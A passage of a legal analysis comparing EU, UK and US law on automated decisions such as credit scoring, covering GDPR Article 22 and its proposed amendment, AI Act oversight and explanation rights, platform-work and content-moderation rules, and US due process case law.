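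The Dun & Bradstreet judgment points to another reason. The Court tied the explanation to the rights to express a view and to contest the decision, reasoning that people cannot properly use these rights if they do not understand why the decision went against them. People often contest a decision to get it corrected, so this reason is also partly about error. But the GDPR gives the right to an explanation to everyone subject to such a decision, including people whose scores are correct. That is close to Waldron's idea that an institution should treat a person as someone with a view of her own to present. The Court relied on the text of the GDPR, without needing to address the moral standing of machines.

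The Court's stated reasons are mainly the risks of error and discrimination. It is also concerned that people be able to contest decisions, a concern that someone who believes in dignity could share. Its judgments offer little support for the stronger claim that being judged by software is wrong in itself. Verdier's remarks about Uber come closer to that claim than anything in SCHUFA or Dun & Bradstreet, but they were comments on a fine and are better evidence of the regulator's attitude than of the law.

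### The proposed amendment

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. It would rewrite Article 22 to allow organisations to make automated decisions only under one of the three existing exceptions, replacing people's right not to be subject to such decisions. The proposal adds that a decision can be necessary under the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

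Replacing the right with a conditional permission would change less than it seems to. "Only where" would still forbid automated decisions outside the exceptions, and an organisation that made one would break the law even if nobody objected. The provision would no longer be worded as a personal right, which might influence how courts resolve doubtful cases. The addition to the contract exception is a smaller change in wording but would affect more people.

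Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, disliked the new structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs that the Council's first compromise had dropped it. In April the Council's note on the second compromise, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the text kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and the form of an individual right. But the governments accepted the Commission's point about contracts. According to the note, a recital would make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if the decision could be made another way.

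The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the draft of 21 May, has the same recital and keeps the three safeguards. The governments do not seem to have considered the change to automated decisions a major reform. In a June note, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the presidency answered complaints about too little simplification with a list of 17 simplifications to the GDPR and the cookie rules, which did not include that change.

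Under the strict reading of "necessary", the van owner can argue that a bank with loan officers does not need to refuse her by software alone. The amendment would remove that argument. The bank could let the scoring system refuse her on its own, provided that it needed a decision about her creditworthiness to conclude a contract and that a person reconsidered the case if she asked. For most private contracts, a rule requiring a human in the decision from the start would become a right to human review afterwards. The change would mainly hurt people who never challenge a refusal, because they would lose the protection of the ban.

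Supporters of the change can reply that the strict reading was never firmly established. The Meta judgment concerned another article, the guidelines already accept automation for large numbers of cases, and lenders across Europe approve and refuse small loans in seconds. Supporters can argue that if the law already allows this in practice, the text should make that clear so that honest banks don't have to guess. This argument has some merit, but accepting it would also reward lenders that automated these decisions before the law clearly allowed it.

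The Council agreed its negotiating mandate, document 14756/26, on 21 October 2026, two weeks after an earlier attempt failed. White describes the mandate's provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention automated decisions, so it is not safe to assume that the mandate kept the May wording on Article 22.

Parliament must adopt its own position before talks on a final text can start. As of 25 October it had not done so, and members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The privacy group noyb judged that 248 of them, all from the centre-right European People's Party, would weaken privacy. Until Parliament and the Council agree, Article 22 applies as adopted in 2016 and as the Court has since interpreted it.

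## What have later European and British laws changed?

The proposed change to Article 22 would let more organisations make decisions with software and involve a person only if someone objects. Newer laws already divide the work between software and people in similar ways. The EU's AI Act mostly requires organisations to supervise their systems, and gives the people affected little more than a right to an explanation. Two other EU laws still entitle people who work through apps and users of online platforms to have a person consider their case. Britain has dropped the general restriction on automated decisions but kept the right to human review.

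### Competent overseers

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI in a similar way to older EU laws on lifts and toys, by making companies control the risks of a product. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III for uses such as hiring, credit scoring, welfare, policing and the courts. The van owner's bank is the "deployer" of its scoring system, and the system's developer is the "provider".

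Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
2. stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide in any particular case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
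5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely by face or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It could not give this job to the clerk who spends ten seconds on each case unless it trained her and let her depart from the score. The bank must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

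But neither article requires anyone to look at the van owner's application. A small trained team that samples refusals, investigates odd patterns and can switch the system off might well satisfy both. The team could override any refusal but wouldn't have to consider each one, and the applicant has no right to speak to them. Article 22 still applies alongside the AI Act, so if software alone refuses her, the bank needs one of that article's three exceptions.

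The AI Act's oversight rules aim mainly at preventing harm. Article 14 gives their purpose as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, describes the risks addressed by the requirements for high-risk systems as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. One of the Act's original recitals describes human oversight as part of making AI a tool that respects dignity and autonomy. Another states that the final decision in court must remain human. These recitals show that the drafters were concerned with more than error rates, but the duties they wrote would be much the same without that concern.

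### An explanation even when a person decided

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer of an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure such as water or electricity supply. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

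Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when a human takes part in the decision. The van owner can ask how much her score mattered even if the loan officer studied it before refusing her. The bank cannot avoid the right by hiring a clerk to confirm refusals, because a decision the clerk bases on the score is also covered. A recital narrows the right somewhat by referring to decisions based "mainly" on the output, so a bank could argue that its officer relied mostly on the interview.

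Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant refused by a solely automated decision would therefore normally use the GDPR's right to information about the logic involved, as the Austrian phone customer did. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. That is fair, but Article 86 could still matter when a person plays some real part in the decision, because the GDPR right probably helps least in those cases.

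The more serious limit is that Article 86 requires the bank only to explain its decision, not to hear the applicant's answer or reconsider. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The van owner would need another law to make that challenge. If the explanation showed that the system marked her down for a career break that mostly women take, she could use discrimination law. She would have no further claim under the Act if it showed only that her bad year counted heavily, though she would understand the refusal.

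Legislators included the article with little debate. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which applies the article to credit scoring, notes that it was added late in the drafting. The paper connects it with the Act's general aim of protecting fundamental rights by making systems auditable, an aim best described as accountability. Someone who accepts Waldron's argument would welcome the reasons the article provides but regret that it does not provide a hearing.

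### What the 2026 delay covers

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament voted on 16 June to postpone them, the Council followed on 29 June, and the amendment took effect on 27 July. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

The official reason was that the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard and were still working on the rest, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliament's research service updated that month. The consumer group BEUC objected in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* that companies using AI for hiring, credit scoring or insurance would not have to prove their systems safe until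 the end of 2027.

The amendment also weakened a staff-training duty that applies to all AI systems. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they must support their staff in developing that understanding. Article 26 will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems, so the change matters most for everyone else who works with AI.

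It is less clear whether people can already use Article 86. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk page, *Article 86*, shows no change to the article. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also says the postponement is limited to Chapter III. On this reading, the right has existed since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

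*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the other view, that the right will have practical effect only from December 2027, in line with the high-risk timetable. Two features of the amended Act support this. First, the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a bank could argue that its scoring system is not yet high-risk. Second, Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before Chapter III applies, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would exempt them from the whole Act, including Article 86, apart from its prohibitions.

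A bank that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid the oversight duties, and perhaps the duty to explain, for as long as it keeps the system. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, but private companies have no such deadline. Lenders do update their models as borrowers' behaviour changes, so how long they can avoid these duties will depend largely on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in its design.

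### Workers whom an app suspends

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives them considerably more protection than the AI Act gives loan applicants, and most of the directive's rules on algorithms cover self-employed workers as well as employees.

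Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that is equally damaging. The rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity. If it had applied to Uber between 2018 and 2022, the company could not have defended its automatic deactivations as necessary for its contracts with drivers. Software may still assign jobs and set pay, although these decisions determine what a driver earns.

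Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the competence and authority to do so. For the most serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay for completed work, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker, or a representative such as a union where national law allows it, can then request a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

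A courier whose account is closed on Monday should therefore learn why that day and get an answer to her objections about two weeks after she makes them. That is a long time without income for someone who lives on delivery fees, which is a good reason to require human review before the suspension as well as afterwards.

The directive also requires platforms to supervise their automated systems. At least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. They must employ enough overseers with the authority to override the software, and may not dismiss or punish them for doing that job. This protection, which has no equivalent in the AI Act, directly addresses the case of the employee whose manager questions her each time she disagrees with the machine. However, a platform can still discourage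 disagreement without punishing anyone, for instance by giving its reviewers too many cases.

Article 1 lists the aims of these rules as transparency, fairness, human oversight, safety and accountability. Equality appears in the periodic evaluations, and the recitals refer to the EU Charter right to working conditions that respect workers' health, safety and dignity. That right covers treatment at work generally, including dangerous machinery and humiliating supervisors, so it offers no particular support for the idea that judgment by software is degrading in itself. The strict rule on suspensions is easier to explain by how much a worker loses and how little bargaining power she has.

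Most workers cannot yet rely on these rights. Until a country passes its own law, a courier generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported that all but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted the first three and found that about half the remaining countries were still debating bills. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". In countries without such a law, workers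 must depend on the GDPR and existing national law.

### Complaints about removed posts and closed accounts

The Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online services since February 2024, allows software to make the first decision but not to handle a complaint about it alone. Suppose a social network's software removes the van owner's business page because it wrongly classifies her advertisement as a scam. The network must give her a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must include the facts relied on, the rule she supposedly broke, whether the network used automated means, and how she can seek redress.

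She then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Article 20 requires the network to decide her complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means". It must restore the page if her complaint shows that the removal was unjustified. People who reported a post can use the same procedure to contest the network's decision to leave it up. Small companies are mostly exempt.

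This is almost a pure right to human review, and it is broader than Article 22 in one respect. It has no threshold of significant effect, so someone who has a single comment removed can use it. The word "supervision" weakens the right, because the article might permit software to draft every answer while one qualified employee supervises thousands of them. However, a recital describes complaints as subject to human review where the platform uses automated means, which suggests that a person considers each one.

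This division of labour suits the problem because a large network removes far more material than its staff could read first, and a wrongly deleted post can usually be restored. A driver who is kept from working for a fortnight cannot get that time back. According to the recitals, the complaint system is needed to provide swift, non-discriminatory, non-arbitrary and fair outcomes. They emphasise freedom of expression among the rights at stake. The rule is mainly about making powerful companies answer for their decisions. It would be odd to defend it on the ground that deletion by software insults the author, since the Act allows software to delete posts.

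### Permission with safeguards in Britain

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law when it left the EU. In 2021 a government taskforce of Conservative MPs recommended abolishing the article. Most respondents to the government's consultation opposed this, and ministers looked for a way to loosen the rule without removing the safeguards. Their bill lapsed at the 2024 election, but the new Labour government revived the plan in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

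The Act replaced Article 22 with four articles, 22A to 22D. An organisation may now make solely automated decisions with significant effects without showing that one of Article 22's three exceptions applies. It still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's interests. It must also tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

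Two restrictions remain. An organisation may fully automate a decision based even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion, only with explicit consent, or when a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. It also may not fully automate a significant decision on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground that covers purposes such as preventing crime and lets organisations skip the usual balancing of interests.

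A British bank could refuse the van owner a loan based on her score alone, even if it employed loan officers who could have seen her. She would be entitled to know about the automated decision and to explain the bad year to a person. An employer could reject her job application in the same way, without having to argue that it had too many applications to read.

Ministers argued that the old rule was confusing and made organisations reluctant to use automation that would help the economy and public services. They said the safeguards would protect people just as well. The complaint about confusion had some basis, since lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 was a ban. The reform settles that question, but organisations must still work out which effects are significant and how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rules.

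The British text defines a solely automated decision more explicitly than the European one. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result. This puts into statute what European regulators had said in guidelines, and a clerk's ten-second review should not count as meaningful involvement. However, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power either to prevent organisations from relying on nominal reviewers or to allow it.

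Campaigners such as the Open Rights Group objected that the reform moves the burden from the organisation, which used to need a justification in advance, to the individual, who must now complain afterwards. They were especially worried about welfare and immigration, where people may lack the time, English or confidence to challenge an official decision. The duty to inform people partly meets this objection, because people who know about a decision can consider contesting it, but it does little for those who never contest anything. The Act also sets no deadline for human review comparable to the two weeks in the Platform Work Directive.

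British statutes have no recitals, and the new articles do not mention dignity. Their safeguards protect a person's ability to respond to a decision and contest it, while the government justified the reform by appealing to growth and legal certainty. In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its decision that British law gives personal data protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, even though the UK Parliament had already passed the reform. That assessment covers British data protection as a whole, so it doesn't prove that the Commission considers the two rules on automated decisions equally good. But the Commission evidently did not consider a general prohibition on automated decisions necessary for Europeans' data to be transferred safely to another country.

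## When does the US Constitution guarantee a hearing before a person?

The US Constitution does not mention automated decisions, so Americans who object to one must rely on its guarantee of due process and on rules that judges developed for human officials.

Private lenders and employers do not have to follow those rules, even if the state licenses them. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania woman argued that her electricity company should have given her notice and a hearing before cutting off her power. The Supreme Court ruled that due process did not bind the company, even though it held a state licence and faced little competition. The van owner might not have a constitutional claim even against a government lender, because due process protects what people already have or are legally entitled to, and most loan schemes leave officials free to refuse. A person has a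 much stronger claim if they already receive a benefit that the law promises to everyone who qualifies.

### Human review without a hearing

In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who doubted that someone was still eligible for welfare discussed it with them. If the caseworker still thought the recipient was ineligible, a supervisor had to agree to stop the payments. The city then sent its reasons to the recipient, who had seven days to send in a written statement and ask a more senior official to review the file. Twenty recipients sued. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs.

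In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York City had to let welfare recipients present their case orally to the official who made the final decision before it stopped their payments. Recipients could also question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The official had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the original decision. The official also had to decide based only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons for the decision.

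New York's procedure failed because the recipient could not speak to the person making the decision, though it would have satisfied a rule that only required that person to be competent. The Court explained that many recipients could not write well, that they could not adapt a written statement to what the official thought important, and that it is hard to judge from a file who is telling the truth. Recipients also could not rely on the caseworker to present their side, since the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against them.

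These are all reasons to expect mistakes. The Court wrote that the hearing had "one function only", which was to protect recipients from wrongly losing their benefits. The opinion mentions dignity, but in a passage about why the country provides welfare. That passage supports paying eligible people without interruption, but it offers little support to someone who was no longer eligible and simply wanted to be heard. Justice Hugo Black dissented, partly because the government would have to keep paying ineligible people until it had held their hearings.

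### The three factors in Mathews

The Supreme Court at first extended *Goldberg*, for example to prisoners at risk of losing sentence reductions they had earned for good conduct. As Resnik explains in *Constituting Security and Fairness*, the Court began to cut back in 1976, in a case about disability benefits. A state agency had concluded from medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. He disputed its findings by letter, but his payments stopped before anyone heard him in person. He could have had a hearing later, but the whole process took more than a year.

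Eldridge lost by six votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell explained in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) that judges deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires should generally consider:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

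Powell thought Eldridge needed an early hearing less than a welfare recipient would. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so a disabled worker might have other income. Decisions were also based mainly on medical evidence, which doctors could give in writing. Hearings would be expensive, because most people would ask for one if their payments continued until the hearing. Justice William Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, replied that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

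The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Reviewers had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that claimants took to the later stage of appeal, but only 3.3% of all decisions. The higher figure covers only people who persisted. Using the lower one as an error rate means assuming that everyone who gave up was correctly refused. Powell gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal.

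### A worked example

Suppose a state uses software to end 10,000 people's benefits each year. Each benefit is worth $1,000 a month, and 4% of the terminations are wrong, so 400 people lose money they are owed. A hearing before a person would cost $300, and holding one in every case would prevent half of the errors. The hearings would cost $3 million in total, or $15,000 for each of the 200 errors prevented.

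Whether that is too much depends on how a mistake affects the person. If an appeal restores the benefit with back pay after six months, the person has temporarily gone without $6,000, and spending $15,000 to prevent this is hard to justify. But the $15,000 may be well worth spending if the person would be evicted in the meantime. Powell drew roughly this distinction between Eldridge's case and *Goldberg*.

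Continuing the payments could cost more than the hearings. If everyone keeps the benefit for one extra month while waiting, the state pays $9.6 million to the 9,600 people who are no longer entitled to it, and the cost per mistake prevented rises to $63,000. Powell counted such payments as a cost and warned that the money might come from other people who deserved help, though an economist might object that money paid to poor people is not used up the way staff time is. The state could save some of this money by holding hearings only for people who ask, but it would then miss mistakes in the other cases.

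The calculation is the same whether a person or a machine prevents the mistake. Suppose a second program could check each case against payroll records and catch the same 200 mistakes for $100,000, or $500 per mistake. A judge weighing Powell's factors would then have no reason to prefer the hearings. The case for hearings would weaken further if the first program were more accurate. If only four of the 10,000 terminations were wrong, hearings for everyone would prevent two mistakes, at $1.5 million each, excluding the extra payments.

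The calculation has no term for dignity. It includes the 9,600 people whose benefits the state rightly ended only as an expense. Many of them may have wanted to explain their circumstances and hear an answer, but that adds nothing to the calculated value of the hearings.

*Mathews* does set a minimum that does not seem to depend on this weighing. Powell wrote that the Court had consistently required "some form of hearing" before someone finally loses a property interest, and he described the essence of due process as notice of the case and an opportunity to meet it. So even a state with perfectly accurate software could not safely assume that it may abolish hearings. The weighing mostly determines when a hearing must take place and what it must include. Waldron could welcome this minimum, but Powell did not explain whether it protects anything besides accuracy, and a written exchange might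 satisfy it.

### Mashaw's criticism and the defence of the test

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Jerry Mashaw criticised the Court for concentrating on technique and neglecting the values behind due process, including dignity. He argued that people who have no part in decisions about themselves lose self-respect, and that this loss matters even if their participation would not have made the decision more accurate. Kenneth Karst similarly objected, in an encyclopedia entry titled *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, that the *Mathews* factors emphasise material costs and benefits and leave out what fair procedure does for a person's sense of self.

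This is a fair description of the test, and counting the value of being heard would change the arithmetic. If the hearings help only the 200 people spared a mistake, the $3 million cost is $15,000 per person helped. If being heard is valuable in itself, the hearings help all 10,000 people, and the cost is $300 each, less than a third of a month's benefit. But a judge would still have to decide whether being heard is worth $300 to someone who will lose the benefit anyway, and whether the state should spend that money on hearings or on larger payments.

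Lawson, Ferguson and Montero defend the test in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood!*, calling it the "lingua franca" of procedural law and arguing that people misunderstand it. One can read the factors as a shared vocabulary for arguing about fairness rather than a fixed formula. Powell's opinion partly supports this reading, since he wrote that cost alone could not settle the question and that more was at stake than weighing budgets against claimants' interests. A judge who reads the test this way could count the chance to speak as part of the private interest.

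Another defence is that judges should rely on things that evidence can test, such as error rates, when they impose a constitutional minimum on every agency in the country. Legislators can still fund more hearings out of respect for claimants. This division of labour is sensible, but people on welfare have little influence over legislators.

The result of the test can also change with the facts. In *Adaptable Due Process*, Parkin argues that changes in welfare since 1970 may require courts to weigh the factors again. Agencies now end benefits through automated decisions that recipients find hard to challenge, which is a reason to require better explanations. More recipients also have jobs and may have to miss work to attend a hearing, so the hearing required in *Goldberg* may suit them less well now.

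### What a denied hearing is worth

American courts recognise that denying someone a hearing can be a wrong in itself. In the 1970s, Chicago schools suspended Jarius Piphus for allegedly smoking cannabis and Silas Brisco for wearing an earring, without giving either boy a proper hearing. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), Justice Powell held for the Court that they could recover damages even if the suspensions were justified, because the right to due process does not depend on the strength of a person's case. But they could recover no more than one dollar unless they proved that the lack of a hearing had caused actual injury.

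The Court applied a fixed-result test here, and the boys passed it. It also accepted that due process serves partly to make people feel that the government has treated them fairly. Powell nevertheless refused to presume that the denial of a hearing had distressed the boys, since a pupil may be upset about the suspension but indifferent to the procedure. They could recover more than a dollar if they proved such distress. An award of one dollar formally acknowledges the wrong but is a very weak deterrent. The Court weakened that deterrent further in 1992, when it held in *Farrar v. Hobby* that someone who wins only nominal damages should usually receive nothing for legal fees.

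*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) creates a different obstacle. The credit bureau TransUnion used software that compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. Because of a false match, a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people whom the software had flagged. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of them could sue in federal court over TransUnion's failure to ensure accuracy. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to other businesses, and the Court found that this harm resembled the traditional wrong of defamation. The other 6,332 had a misleading alert in their files but had not shown that any business saw it.

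Under *TransUnion*, a plaintiff can sue in federal court over an intangible harm only if it is closely related to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Congress cannot open the federal courts to a claim merely by making the conduct illegal. Suppose Congress gave the van owner a right to have a human decide her loan application, and the bank's software then correctly refused her. If she admitted that an officer would also have refused her, she would have to show that being judged by software resembles a harm that courts have traditionally recognised, and there is no obvious one.

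The ruling does not prevent state courts from hearing such claims. It is also less of a problem for someone whom the government denies a constitutional hearing, because the majority recognised that intangible harms specified in the Constitution can be grounds for suing in federal court. Three months earlier, in *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski*, the Court had held that a claim for nominal damages is enough for a lawsuit over a past violation of someone's rights to continue.

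### Rulings on algorithms

The best-known American case on algorithms, *State v. Loomis* (2016), arose from a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The program's maker kept secret how it weighted the factors. Loomis argued that this secrecy denied him due process, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Huq explains that the court reasoned that the program used only public data and information Loomis had supplied, so he could deny or explain that information.

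This reasoning is weak. Loomis could correct a false entry in his record, but he could not discover how much his age or a past arrest had counted against him. The court did rule that judges may consider a score but may not treat it as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. It also required reports containing scores to include written warnings about the program's limits. A judge who reads the warnings will know to be cautious, but will have little idea how far to discount the score.

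In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged a program Idaho used to set their care budgets. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting budgets without adequate notice. In 2016 the trial judge held that the program itself violated due process because the state had built it on data so unreliable that its results were arbitrary. He ordered the state to fix the program, test it regularly, give people proper explanations, and make sure those who could not manage an appeal alone had someone to help them.

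*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned a secret formula that rated teachers by their pupils' test results. The district used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. A federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district also could not easily correct a mistake, since changing one teacher's score might alter the others. The judge did not order the company that owned the formula to reveal it, reasoning that if secrecy made due process impossible, the district should stop using the formula for dismissals. The parties then settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

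In 2019, another federal appeals court allowed people accused by Michigan's unemployment fraud system to sue state officials over the lack of notice and a hearing.

The most important recent ruling is *Chianne D. v. Harris*. On 6 January 2026, Judge Marcia Morales Howard held that the letters Florida sent when it ended people's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, violated due process. According to Washington County News (2026), 497,918 people lost coverage on income grounds between March 2023 and March 2024 and had not regained it by the end of that period. The ruling also described faults in the state's decades-old computer system, but the lawsuit was about the letters.

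Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026) summarise the ruling in *Case Explainer* for the National Health Law Program, which helped to represent the families. The letters did not state the income or household size that Florida had used, so recipients could not tell whether it had made a mistake. Florida argued that they could find out in other ways, such as by phone. But its call centre blocked 54% of calls, and people who got through often received wrong information. An agent told one mother of a newborn that she earned too much, when her income should not have counted. Another mother, Lily Mezquita, took time off work to wait on hold, and her family still wrongly lost coverage at least four times in a year. The families needed to reach someone who understood their case and could correct it, not just any person.

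Howard ordered Florida to state in each letter whose coverage was ending and why, including the household size, the income it had counted and the limit it had applied. She did not require a human to make the decision. The appeals court affirmed her ruling on 4 November 2026 and left the order in place, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*. Venkatasubban (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* that the letters had sometimes confused even state employees.

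The case also gives courts reason to doubt agencies' claims about the government's burden under *Mathews*. Florida had maintained that it could not fix the letters, but it fixed them within months of the court order (Venkatasubban 2026, *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices*). Agencies usually know far more than claimants about what a change would cost, and they have an incentive to exaggerate it.

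### Citron's technological due process

The legal scholar Danielle Citron anticipated many of these problems in *Technological Due Process* (2008). One of her examples was Colorado, where programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. An ordinary hearing may not expose such a mistake, because the hearing officer may assume the computer applied the law correctly.

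Citron proposed that automated systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. Under her proposal, agencies would teach hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail how much they relied on the computer. Agencies would also test their software, make its rules public, and avoid automating decisions that call for discretion.

She also argued that judges undervalue hearings about software when they apply *Mathews* one claimant at a time. If all 400 mistakes in the worked example came from one wrongly coded rule, a single hearing that exposed the rule could save the other 399 people too, even if it cost thousands of dollars in expert testimony. This argument depends on the agency correcting the rule for everyone, and a hearing officer who can decide only one person's case may have no power to order that. The Idaho judge's order for regular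 testing of the program came closer to what Citron had in mind.

### Whether a person must decide

No American court appears to have held that due process gives people a right to have a human decide their case, as distinct from a right to notice, reasons and a real chance to find mistakes. *Loomis* comes closest, and Huq reads it as requiring a human judge to be involved. But Wisconsin had not tried to replace the judge, so the court had to decide only how much weight a judge could give the risk score.

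The Constitution's clearest guarantee of human deciders is the right to a jury in serious criminal cases. The Supreme Court has held that a judge may not decide in the jury's place whether the prosecution has proved every element of the crime. Huq argues that if a judge cannot replace the jury, a machine certainly cannot. But most defendants plead guilty, so few face a jury.

For other decisions, neither *Goldberg* nor *Mathews* settles whether a person must conduct the hearing, and the answer may depend on what a hearing is for. The justices who decided *Goldberg* had a human official in mind, and Huq finds it arguably difficult to make sense of a "hearing" in which no person listens or reads. But if a hearing serves only to prevent mistakes, a state could argue that a language model should conduct it once the model makes fewer mistakes than the state's officials. A claimant could reply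 that *Mathews* guarantees at least a right to answer the government, and that someone in the government must therefore be listening.

Even when the law requires an official to decide, claimants have little chance of proving that the official merely approved someone else's conclusion. In 1936, the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture could not set fees at livestock markets without considering the evidence, because "the one who decides must hear". When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that lawyers should never have questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record and reached his decision. Courts still rarely allow such questions without strong evidence of bad faith. An American who suspects an official of rubber-stamping a computer's output is therefore in a weaker position than the drivers in Amsterdam, who won because Uber could not show what its employees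 had done.

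## What do American statutes give people refused by an algorithm?

Statutes can give people more protection than the Constitution does, and they can bind private banks. Since the 1970s, Congress has regulated how lenders refuse applicants. Colorado and California are also due to apply rules written specifically for automated decisions from 1 January 2027.

### What lenders must tell an applicant

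Suppose the van owner lives in Denver and applies to a bank there. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the bank must normally tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application. If it refuses, she is entitled to its specific reasons, though as a business borrower she may have to ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the bank must name the factors that lowered her score, such as irregular income, and may not say merely that she failed to reach a qualifying score. It need not say how or why those factors counted against her. If the reason given is "length of employment", for example, she will not learn how much longer she should have worked. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case would be more useful to her, because it shows how different data would have changed the result.

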